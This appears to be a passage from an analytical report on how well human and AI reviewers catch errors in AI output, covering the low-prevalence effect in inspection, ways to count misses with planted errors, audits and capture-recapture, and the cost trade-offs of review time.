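*Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) reviews the early experiments. In 1968, Harris gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task with a different defect rate for each group, and inspectors caught a smaller share of the defects when defects were rarer. Fox and Haslegrave (1969) had inspectors look for faulty screws. When the screws lay still, the detection rate rose linearly with the share of faulty screws. When the screws passed on a conveyor at 52 feet a minute, the defect rate made no significant difference to detection, perhaps because the belt's speed mattered so much more.

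A simulated inspection of ball bearings by Sosnowy (1967) had the opposite result. Rarity reduced detection only at a fast pace of 240 bearings a minute, so it is unclear whether hurrying increases or reduces the effect of rarity.

Drury and Addison (1973) studied inspectors at a factory making colour television tubes. Special examiners rechecked samples of what the inspectors had accepted and rejected. After 12 weeks, the factory moved the examiners closer to the inspectors, who then learned the results much sooner. The study continued for another 11 weeks. Inspectors caught a smaller share of faults when faults were rarer. With faster feedback, they became better at telling good glass from faulty, and they began adjusting how readily they rejected a tube to the quality of the incoming glass. But that quality varied by itself from week to week, so the study was not a controlled test of rarity.

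Embrey also describes evidence from Colquhoun that detection depends on the share of items that are faulty, not on how many faults an inspector encounters per hour. If so, a checker can't stay alert by working faster to encounter errors more often.

### Searching for very rare targets

Many of the industrial studies used batches in which 5% to 35% of items were faulty. Psychologists have since tested lower rates. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in artificial baggage images. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. This low-prevalence effect has appeared in many other search tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates rising from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers changed only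 the prevalence.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal work over many months. Only three or four women per thousand screened have cancer, so cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than double the rate in the test, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. The cases were the same, so harder images can't explain the difference, but radiologists may also concentrate more when they know they are being tested.

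The best evidence on items that appear near 0.1% of the time comes from a game, *Airport Scanner*, in which players look for illegal items in luggage. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

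Those percentages are for each kind of item, so a player might see illegal items often and still miss a rare kind. Players would also have had little practice recognising the rarest items, which probably explains some of the gap. Something similar could happen with AI output. If 5% of reports contain an error but only one in a thousand contains an invented quotation, reviewers may become good at catching wrong figures but miss most of the invented quotations.

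### Stopping sooner or demanding more evidence

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for the low-prevalence effect. One is that people stop searching sooner. When errors are rare, a checker can give up on an item without consequence almost every time, so giving up a little earlier on the next one seems safe. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. The detection curve stays the same, but the checker moves left along it by spending less time on each item.

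Even a checker who weighed costs and benefits exactly would stop sooner when they believe errors are rarer. Under the previous section's formula for the best checking time, a tenfold fall in the believed error rate shortens that time by κ × ln 10, or about 2.3κ. In that section's example, where κ is 2 minutes, the reduction would be 4.6 minutes, which is more than the 3.6 minutes the checker spent when expecting errors in 20% of reports.

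People also demand stronger evidence before calling something an error when errors are rare. Suppose a checker gives every item a suspicion score and rejects anything above a threshold. Correct items average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half of the items are faulty, a threshold of 1 leads to the fewest mistakes, catching 84% of errors and rejecting 16% of correct items. If one in ten is faulty, the best threshold is 2.1, which catches only 46% of errors but rejects just 2% of correct items. If one in a hundred is faulty, the best threshold is 3.3, which catches 10% of errors.

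The checker is equally good at telling right from wrong in all three cases, but it has less reason to believe that a suspicious item is faulty when errors are rarer. These thresholds are best only if a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold for an error rate of one in a hundred is 1 again. A higher threshold lowers the detection ceiling because the checker lets through more of the errors it sees.

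The table shows how each mechanism would change detection for a checker with a κ of 10 seconds. When errors are common, this checker searches each item for 20 seconds and has a detection ceiling of 90%.

| | Seconds spent searching | Ceiling | Errors caught | Caught if the search takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors common | 20 | 90% | 78% | 88% |
| Errors rare, checker stops sooner | 10 | 90% | 57% | 78% |
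| Errors rare, checker demands more evidence | 20 | 60% | 52% | 59% |
| Errors rare, checker does both | 10 | 60% | 38% | 52% |

More searching fully makes up for the errors a checker misses by stopping sooner, but it does little for a checker who sees errors and accepts them. That checker needs a reason to reject more readily, such as a clearer standard or a higher penalty for misses.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. This favours the second mechanism, but not decisively, because the calculation uses only hits and false alarms, and both can also fall when people stop searching sooner. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

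Making people take longer does not necessarily make them search more thoroughly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before people could answer. Another remedy used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they still did not search more thoroughly. A rule that reviewers must keep each AI draft open for five minutes might fail in the same way.

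Inattention could explain why people miss rare targets more often. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and took slightly longer to decide correctly that there was no T.

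Most of the low-prevalence effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, though Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably has some direct effect too. The measure of mind wandering relies on self-reports, and the task, searching 1,420 displays of letters, was unusually dull. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a slow review is a careful one.

### How checkers learn that errors are rare

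People adjust to rare targets partly through feedback, nearly all of which confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "absent" was larger in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. When people sort items along a continuous scale and nobody tells them whether they are right, they tend to widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer of AI drafts, who seldom learns promptly whether each decision was right, might therefore start objecting to harmless wording once real errors become scarce, producing more false alarms rather than more misses. But radiologists also get only partial feedback, and they missed more cancers when cancers were rare, so reviewers can't rely on a lack of feedback to keep them from missing rare errors.

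### Bursts of frequent targets and planted errors

Telling people to try harder probably isn't enough. Wolfe argues in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over the tendency to miss rare targets. Rewards helped somewhat in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

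The most promising remedy is to make targets common for a while. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms.

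Becker and colleagues repeated this with 102 students looking for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, which came without feedback. Midway through, some students also got a burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of which contained a T. The others got 50 extra displays with a T, scattered among the ordinary ones. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

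The benefit of a burst continues after the burst ends, but nobody has established for how long. In Wolfe's experiments it lasted into later blocks with rare targets and no feedback. In the repetition by Becker and colleagues, students spent about three seconds on each display, so the 125 displays after the burst took only about seven minutes. Wolfe mentions some evidence that bursts help airport screeners, but had not been able to try them in radiology. A manager who gave reviewers a burst of faulty drafts would have little basis for predicting whether it still helped days later.

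Scattering planted errors through the work avoids this problem because the reminders continue throughout. Many countries require airports to use a similar system, which projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

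Planted errors may help only with errors of the same kind. In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests that this is because planting changed the order of people's search. They examined about the same number of letters with or without planted targets, but looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often. On the detection curve, planting shortened κ for one kind of target without making the search more thorough. Reviewers who often see planted wrong figures might therefore become quicker at checking figures but no better at noticing a missing warning.

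Planting errors also takes a lot of work when real errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 reports contain an error, someone would have to add 100 faulty reports to bring the prevalence to 10%, and then make sure none reached a customer. If this raised detection from 60% to 70%, reviewers would catch one more real error. If false alarms also rose from 2% to 4%, they would reject about 20 more correct reports.

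### The gap for text, code and AI output

Caruso and colleagues drew on searches of medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, and in most of the low-prevalence conditions, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time. There seems to be no published experiment in which people checked prose, code or AI output at several error rates down to 1% or below. One obstacle is that a test at a 0.1% error rate needs thousands of items to include a handful of errors. Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer can't provide this evidence, because none of the drafts in the condition with a stated error rate of 2% contained an error.

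In the experiments on AI-written assertions, greenhouse-gas figures and agent-written code, about half to two-thirds of the items were wrong. If rarity affects these checks as it affects visual search, the same people would catch a smaller share of the errors in the output of a system that is right 99% of the time.

The size of that drop is hard to guess. Someone who reads a report from start to finish can't stop searching as easily as someone glancing over an image, but can easily stop opening the sources. When the hard part is judging a passage, a change in how much evidence people need before they call something an error may matter more than a change in how long they look.

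### Watching the process instead of the product

Manufacturers with very few defects rely less on finding them. In the panel paper by See and colleagues, Drury observes that human detection becomes ineffective when the defect rate is about one in a million. Engineers instead look for precursors of defects through statistical process control, measuring the process and acting when it drifts.

The method works because a small drift is much easier to detect than a rare defect. For example, a machine might bore holes averaging 10.00 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, where a hole is defective if it differs from 10.00 mm by more than 0.05 mm. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, fewer than one hole in a million is defective. A worn tool that moves the average to 10.02 mm would raise this to about 1,350 in a million. An inspector looking for defects among 25 holes would almost certainly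 find none. But measuring those holes would reveal the shift, because their average normally varies by only about 0.002 mm.

For AI output, the closest equivalents would be things that software can measure in every draft, such as the share of citations that don't lead to a real source, the share of figures that don't appear in the source, and how often the model changes its answer when asked the same question twice. A jump in one of these after a change of model or instructions would be a good reason to check more drafts.

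The main weakness of the analogy with process control is that a false sentence in a report need not be the extreme of anything that software measures. A hole is defective when its diameter is too far from the target, so measuring the diameter also shows how close the process is to producing defects. But a model may misread one unusual contract while every citation works and all its repeated answers agree. A tool also tends to wear gradually, whereas an AI system's error rate can change abruptly when users start asking about a new subject. Even in manufacturing, Drury notes, companies often misuse process control.

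Even an imperfect warning sign could help decide where people should look. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and software flags 100 drafts that include 5 of those 10, then 5% of the flagged drafts contain errors. Reviewers would encounter errors more often in that group and have more reason to keep looking. Among the other 900 drafts, the rate is about 0.6%. Reviewers would be more likely to miss an error there, and checking those drafts might not be worthwhile.

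## How misses can be counted when the right answer is unknown

Calculating a detection probability requires knowing how many errors were present, and as in the Cisco code reviews, a count of the errors found doesn't give that total. Scoring a checker therefore requires a reference verdict, the answer treated as correct. The possible sources of that verdict depend on the output being checked.

Scoring a checker therefore requires a reference verdict, the answer treated as correct. Where that verdict can come from depends on the output.

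### Exact checks, later events and disagreement

Some outputs can be checked against an exact source or by a machine, as when a revenue figure is compared with the company's filing. Formal proofs are the extreme case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The software accepts the proof, although no human has read all of it, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. A detection curve has a definite meaning for such outputs because the number of errors doesn't depend on another reader's opinion. However, the check covers only one question, so a figure can match the filing and still be the wrong one to quote.

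For other outputs, the right answer is known only later. An AI-written patch may crash after release, or a memo may predict that a regulator will approve a merger by June. The curve is still meaningful for these outputs, but nobody can plot it until the outcomes are known. Even then, an outcome can leave it unclear whether the reviewer missed an error. If the memo gave approval an 80% chance and the regulator refused, that estimate may still have been right.

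Experts disagree about some outputs. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked the errors in the same summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their overlap was 0.20 by a strict measure and 0.34 by a looser one. A reviewer who caught every error the first group marked would score poorly against the second group's marks. Detection probability is therefore undefined until someone chooses a standard, and the curve then shows how agreement with that standard rises with time. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) suggests giving new annotators the same instructions and no time limit, then using their systematic departures from the reference to estimate how much error comes from the task's ambiguity.

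Many documents mix all of these. A market report, for example, may contain figures, a forecast and advice. A researcher can measure an inspection-rate curve for the figures even if people disagree about the advice.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to know how many errors there are is to plant them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) did this because natural model errors are hard to control, inserting one error into each of 42 otherwise correct chains of reasoning and checking each by hand. The share caught is then easy to calculate, but it describes planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

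Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), whose comparison of AI code reviewers Lijo cites, warn that planted defects can overstate detection. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured the gap on 42 circuit designs. Each had a correct version, a version with a real bug written by an AI model, and a version with a planted bug that changed a single operation. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud attributes the difference to the planted bug changing one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. There seems to be no matched comparison for human reviewers.

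The gap was wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a score for deciding whether to withhold an AI system's answers to database questions. Checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the score stopped only 43.7% of the system's real wrong answers. It also stopped about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it was hardly more likely to stop a real error than a correct answer.

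Tests with planted errors don't always overstate how many real errors a checker catches. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators rated AI-made student mistakes as more plausible than real ones (4.27 against 3.78), though the AI-made mistakes covered a narrower range. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 false statements that people had identified in 1,161 real peer reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms.

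Even realistic errors give a misleading total if the mix is wrong. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity in recent scientific papers. These are the shares that ten AI reviewers caught, on average, in the astrophysics papers:

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
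| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |

A test split equally between citation errors and number errors would give a detection rate of about 38%. If nine in ten real errors were in citations, the true rate would be about 20%. The severity labels can also be misleading, because reviewers caught "subtle" general errors, such as typos, more often than "clear" ones, such as a method that doesn't match the results.

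People, too, catch larger errors more often than smaller ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts said how far they agreed with an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test on medical physics calculations, one AI model caught 64% of planted errors that changed the result by under 5% and 93% of those that changed it by over 20%, though only 22 errors were in the smaller group.

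Researchers can choose the mix of error types without meaning to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that the first errors planted in ten psychology papers were too easy, and replaced them with subtler ones, many of them deletions. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that filtering out unsuitable planted errors removed nearly all of one type. Matching the mix to real life would require knowing how common each type of error is, which nobody knows. Researchers can instead reuse real AI errors, but if reviewers found those errors, the collection leaves out the ones that reviewers miss. Mahmud's real bugs largely avoid this problem because simulation exposed them.

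Planting also leaves the document's original errors in place. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a correct report of an original error counted as a false alarm, because the score recognised only planted errors. A document can contain many original errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.66 errors in each. People confirmed 83.2% of the flags in a sample of papers, and the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. Together, these figures suggest that the checker found about 3.9 real errors per paper, out of about 6.5 present if it finds original errors as often as planted ones. If it finds only 40% of original errors, about 9.7 are present.

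With planted errors, a company can count misses even in work that no reviewer opened, which is hard to do any other way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes scattering flaws through all the work of a company's AI agents and counting those that neither automated monitors nor people catch.

### Blind audits and later failures

In a blind audit, a second person rechecks finished work without knowing what the first reviewer decided or how long they took. This finds natural errors, but auditors miss errors too. Suppose 100 documents each contain one error. A reviewer catches 60 at a slow pace and 30 at a fast one, and an auditor finds half of the errors the reviewer missed at each pace. The measured catch rate is then 75% (60 of 80) at the slow pace and 46% (30 of 65) at the fast one. Both figures are higher than the true rates of 60% and 30%, but they correctly show that the reviewer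 catches more at the slow pace.

Lijo similarly notes that when an audit compares two ways of working and misses the same share of errors in both, the difference in escaped errors will look smaller than it is, but the audit can't create a difference where there is none. An audit that is better at catching one kind of error can produce a false difference. If AI errors are more plausible than human ones, auditors will probably miss a larger share of them, and AI drafts will look cleaner than they are.

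Misses can be counted as failures come to light, without an auditor looking for them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that in one AI system in live use, failures that looked like normal output took between 13 hours and 60 days to be discovered. Anyone who counted after a week would have left out the errors not yet found and overestimated how many the checks had caught.

Many errors never surface, so a record of fixes, like a count of reverts, leaves out much of what was wrong. *PROBE* (2026) scored ten AI models by whether they could find the bugs that software maintainers went on to fix. The best model found 20.8% of them, yet a separate panel of AI judges rated most of the models' findings as real bugs. The models tended to find local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with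 Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used a reference list of vulnerabilities confirmed by a security engineer, which keeps out false entries but can't add missing ones.

### The two-reviewer estimate

Two imperfect reviewers can provide an estimate of what both of them missed. Suppose they check the same documents separately. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also caught 60% of all the errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, which must be 40:

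total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors out of an estimated 40, so both missed an estimated 4. The first reviewer's detection probability is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%.

According to Takamatsu and colleagues, ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections in 1992. It requires a record of which errors both people found, and it assumes that one reviewer is no more likely to find an error if the other has found it. Plausible errors break that assumption. If the documents also contained 20 plausible errors that both reviewers missed, neither list would change. The estimate would still be 40 although the true total was 60, and the first reviewer's detection probability would be 50%.

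The formula also undercounts when some errors are hard, but not impossible, to catch. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 90% of 50 easy errors and 10% of 50 hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, but 41 of these are on both lists, because both lists consist mostly of easy errors. The formula then gives a total of 61 errors instead of 100.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in papers, which allows a test with a known total. Their two best-performing agent systems caught 125 and 108 of the 177 errors in the astrophysics papers. The published correlation between the two systems implies that they caught about 87 of the same errors.

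| | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total | Actual total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| With 20 errors that fool both | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Half easy, half hard | 50 | 50 | 41 | 61 | 100 | 2 | 41 |
| Two AI reviewers | 125 | 108 | 87 | 155 | 177 | 9 | 31 |

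The estimated total number of errors for the AI reviewers is only 12% too low, but the reviewers jointly missed more than three times as many errors as the method estimates. The correlation between the reviewers was just 0.27.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording, they will find few of the same errors even if little is left to find. False alarms also raise the estimate. If the six errors that only the second reviewer reported were all false alarms, the estimated total would be 30 × 18 ÷ 18 = 30, not 40. Since these biases can partly cancel out, an estimate that looks reasonable may still be wrong.

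### When the reference verdict is wrong

If a checker and an expert both accept an invented quotation, and the expert's opinion is the reference verdict, the checker's miss counts as a correct acceptance. Naito describes an appeal over a filing that cited nonexistent cases. The lawyer who filed it didn't catch them, and neither did the trial court, which relied on them in its order. If that order were the reference verdict, the lawyer's miss would also count as a correct acceptance.

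An expert who is fooled in this way can completely hide a low detection ceiling. Suppose a checker has a search time constant of 10 seconds and a ceiling of 80%, and the 20% of errors that the checker would never catch also fool the expert. Those errors are then left out of the total. At 40 seconds per item the checker catches 79% of all errors but seems to catch 98%. The curve keeps its shape but appears to rise to 100%, so a manager would conclude that the checker could catch nearly every error with more time. This matters for the dispute over whether AI errors defeat judgement, because the expert's count would exclude the errors in dispute.

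Scoring checkers against an expert's judgment counts a false alarm each time a checker rejects an error the expert missed. If slower checkers catch more of these errors, slowing down will seem to cause more false alarms than it really does.

A reference can also label correct items as faulty. Mahmud found that 6 of the 120 supposedly faulty circuits worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses. A perfect reviewer would have accepted them and so scored only 114 out of 120, or 95%.

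A catch should count only if the checker identifies the actual error, because a checker who rejects a report for the wrong reason may send it back with the error still in it. One of Mahmud's AI reviewers, Llama 3.3 70B, classified 74% of the faulty circuits as faulty but identified the real fault in only 41%.

### Using stronger AI reviewers as the reference

A strong AI model could recheck every draft for far less than an expert would charge, and it might find errors that people overlook. But it might also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft, or as the reviewers it is supposed to score. If reviewers used a similar model to help them check, they would agree with the recheck partly because the two models are alike.

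Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models, each model's five answers all agreed on 93% to 94% of the circuits, and taking the majority answer did not improve accuracy.

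The bias also varies in direction. *Checking the Checkers* describes AI judges of mathematical answers as leaning towards acceptance, which would hide misses and raise the apparent ceiling. Mahmud's twelve reviewers wrongly rejected correct circuits 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, which would add nonexistent errors to the count.

A more defensible use is to have AI reviewers flag possible errors and people check each one against the source. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of AI models flagged 97.4% of the translation errors the author had marked, but also flagged many sound translations. A person checking these flags could remove the false ones but would learn nothing about the errors the panel missed.

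Litvak's planted errors show that such a panel can overlook omissions. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If the pooled findings had been the reference, the best system would have scored 71 out of 93, or 76%, and the seven omissions would not have counted as misses. To find errors like these, someone would have to check a random sample of the drafts that the panel passed against everything the drafts should have contained.

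## At what throughput a human check stops paying for itself

A check costs the checker's time and saves the trouble that escaped errors would have caused. Suppose that an escaped error costs c minutes of someone's time later on, and that an error caught in the check takes R minutes to repair. Each catch then saves c − R minutes. If s(t) is the detection probability after t minutes of checking, f(t) is the false-alarm rate and F is the number of minutes a false alarm wastes, the average saving per item is

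net minutes saved = q × s(t) × (c − R) − t − (1 − q) × f(t) × F

where q is the error prevalence. The break-even rate is the inspection rate above which this figure is negative.

Lijo illustrates the trade-off with an error that takes up 600 minutes if it escapes the check and 10 minutes to repair if it is caught, and a search time constant κ of 5 minutes. At a prevalence of 2%, catching every error would save 0.02 × 590 = 11.8 minutes per report. A checker who spends 5 minutes on each report catches 63% of the errors. This saves 7.5 minutes per report on average, 2.5 minutes more than the check takes.

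Industrial engineers have already studied this tradeoff. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992), from the University at Buffalo, derives the speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. It covers several types of fault, and both self-paced inspectors and those who must keep up with a line. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) does the same for systematic search.

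### The error rate at which checking starts to pay

The simplest case has an exponential curve, a ceiling of 1, no start-up time and no false alarms. The first moments of such a check are the most productive. At a prevalence of 2%, the checker begins by saving 11.8 ÷ 5 = 2.36 minutes of later trouble per minute of work, and the return falls from there. If the return starts below one minute per minute, it never recovers and no check can pay. Lijo therefore puts the threshold at

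q† = κ ÷ (c − R) = 5 ÷ 590 = 0.85%

Above q†, the earlier formula for the best checking time becomes κ × ln(q ÷ q†) once it allows for the cost of repairs. These are the results for a calibrated checker, meaning one who knows the true error rate:

| Error prevalence | Best time per report | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
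| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The last column shows that the calibrated checker lets through exactly the same number of errors whether the AI's error rate is 20% or 2%, because the checker checks less as the AI improves. Until the error rate falls below q†, a better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape. A company that used the saved time to triple its output would triple that number. This would be a problem in fields such as patent examination or litigation, where, according to Naito, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters.

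A checker who trusts the AI too much works faster but misses more errors. If the true error rate is 10% and the checker believes it is 1%, they spend 0.8 minutes per report instead of 12.3 and miss 85 errors per 1,000 reports instead of 8.5. Lijo shows that underestimating the error rate by a factor of m adds κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per item to the total time, including later trouble from missed errors, provided that the checker still does some checking. With m = 10, the total rises by 33.5 minutes, even though the checking itself takes about 12 minutes less. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only 7 minutes, so trusting the AI too little is much safer than trusting it too much.

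### What changes with the shape of the curve

Lijo tried two other detection curves, one where the chance of finding an error in the next minute falls as the search goes on and one where it rises. In both cases, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed as the AI improved. The harm from over-trust depended less on the curve. In all 12 comparisons, the over-trusting checker was at least as fast and let through at least as many errors, and in 11 of them it was faster and let through more. Lijo also proves that the direction of this effect is the same for any detection curve.

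The share of escaped errors stays constant only if the checker also reads for the whole planned time. If the checker stops at the first error, the share of reports that go out with an error rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% at a prevalence of 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

Systematic search changes the result more. At the same rate of coverage, it finds everything in κ minutes, and the share found rises linearly with time. The threshold is still 0.85%, but every minute up to the fifth is worth as much as the first, so the checker should inspect either the whole item or none of it. Baudin (2017) describes a similar rule that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. That rule has a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything, so there is no best inspection speed to look for.

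### How start-up time creates a speed limit

In the simplest case, even a very fast check is worth doing as long as the error rate is above q†. At a prevalence of 2%, a 30-second check catches under 10% of errors but still saves 1.1 minutes of later trouble. Only a check longer than about 10.3 minutes takes more time than it saves. A manager who cuts reviews from four minutes to one loses more than half of the benefit, but the check is still worth doing. The same is true for any curve that is steepest at the beginning.

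A break-even rate therefore exists only if something spoils the first moments of a check. Start-up time does so, because it costs minutes and catches nothing. With two minutes of start-up, the same costs and a prevalence of 2%, the net saving is

11.8 × (1 − e^(−(t − 2)/5)) − t

for any check longer than two minutes. This is positive only between about 4.2 and 8.7 minutes, or roughly 7 to 14 reports an hour. A reviewer who handles 20 an hour does worse than one who checks nothing. Even at the best pace, about 6.3 minutes per report, the check saves only half a minute. The range widens quickly as errors become more common:

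| Error prevalence | Fastest pace that pays | Best pace | Slowest pace that pays | Net saving at best pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None |
| 2% | 14 an hour | 9.5 an hour | 6.9 an hour | 0.5 minutes |
| 5% | 25 an hour | 5.5 an hour | 2.0 an hour | 13.6 minutes |
| 10% | 27 an hour | 4.2 an hour | 1.0 an hour | 39.7 minutes |

At 1% prevalence, a check is not worthwhile at any speed, even though 1% is above q†, because the two minutes of start-up raise the minimum prevalence for a worthwhile check from 0.85% to 1.85%. The start-up also limits the pace to under 30 reports an hour, however common errors are, because a faster reviewer would never finish it. A systematic searcher with the same start-up time would break even at about 17 reports an hour instead of 14, so the break-even pace depends little on which of the two Buffalo models is more accurate.

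Because of start-up time, a small improvement in the AI can more than double the number of escaped errors. When prevalence is just above 1.85%, a calibrated checker still checks, and 0.85% of reports go out with an error. If prevalence falls just below 1.85%, the checker stops and the share rises to 1.85%, even though both decisions are right on cost grounds.

A curve that starts flat has a similar effect, even without a fixed start-up time. On Lijo's curve with a rising chance of detection, a check at 2% prevalence is worth doing only if it lasts at least 2.4 minutes, which limits the checker to about 25 reports an hour.

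### Hurrying through everything or skipping some

Reviewers often have more to check than they have time for. In Naito's formulation, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewers' total time. A reviewer with 450 minutes and 200 reports, at a prevalence of 2%, has 2.25 minutes for each report if the time is spread evenly.

| | Hurry through all 200 | Check some at the best pace and skip the rest |
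|---|---|---|
| No start-up time | Saves 405 minutes | Saves 263 minutes (105 reports checked) |
| Two minutes of start-up | Loses 335 minutes | Saves 36 minutes (71 reports checked) |

Start-up time makes a brief look at every report the worst choice, although it would be the best one otherwise. The reviewer should instead check 71 of the 200 reports properly and leave the rest unopened. Many organisations would find it hard to admit to this policy, but it would let fewer errors through than quickly approving all 200.

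Skipping some reports saves more time if the reviewer can tell which ones are riskier. If half of the reports have an error rate of 3.6% and the other half 0.4%, checking only the first half saves an average of 3.5 minutes per report, including the unchecked ones, while checking everything saves 0.5 minutes per report.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much reviewers could skip in six kinds of financial document work. When the AI gave no confidence rating, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything. Asking it to cite its sources and rate its confidence reduced the share they had to review to 49% and kept remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. On summaries of real filings, though, the confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong statements hardly better than chance.

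### A lower ceiling and false alarms

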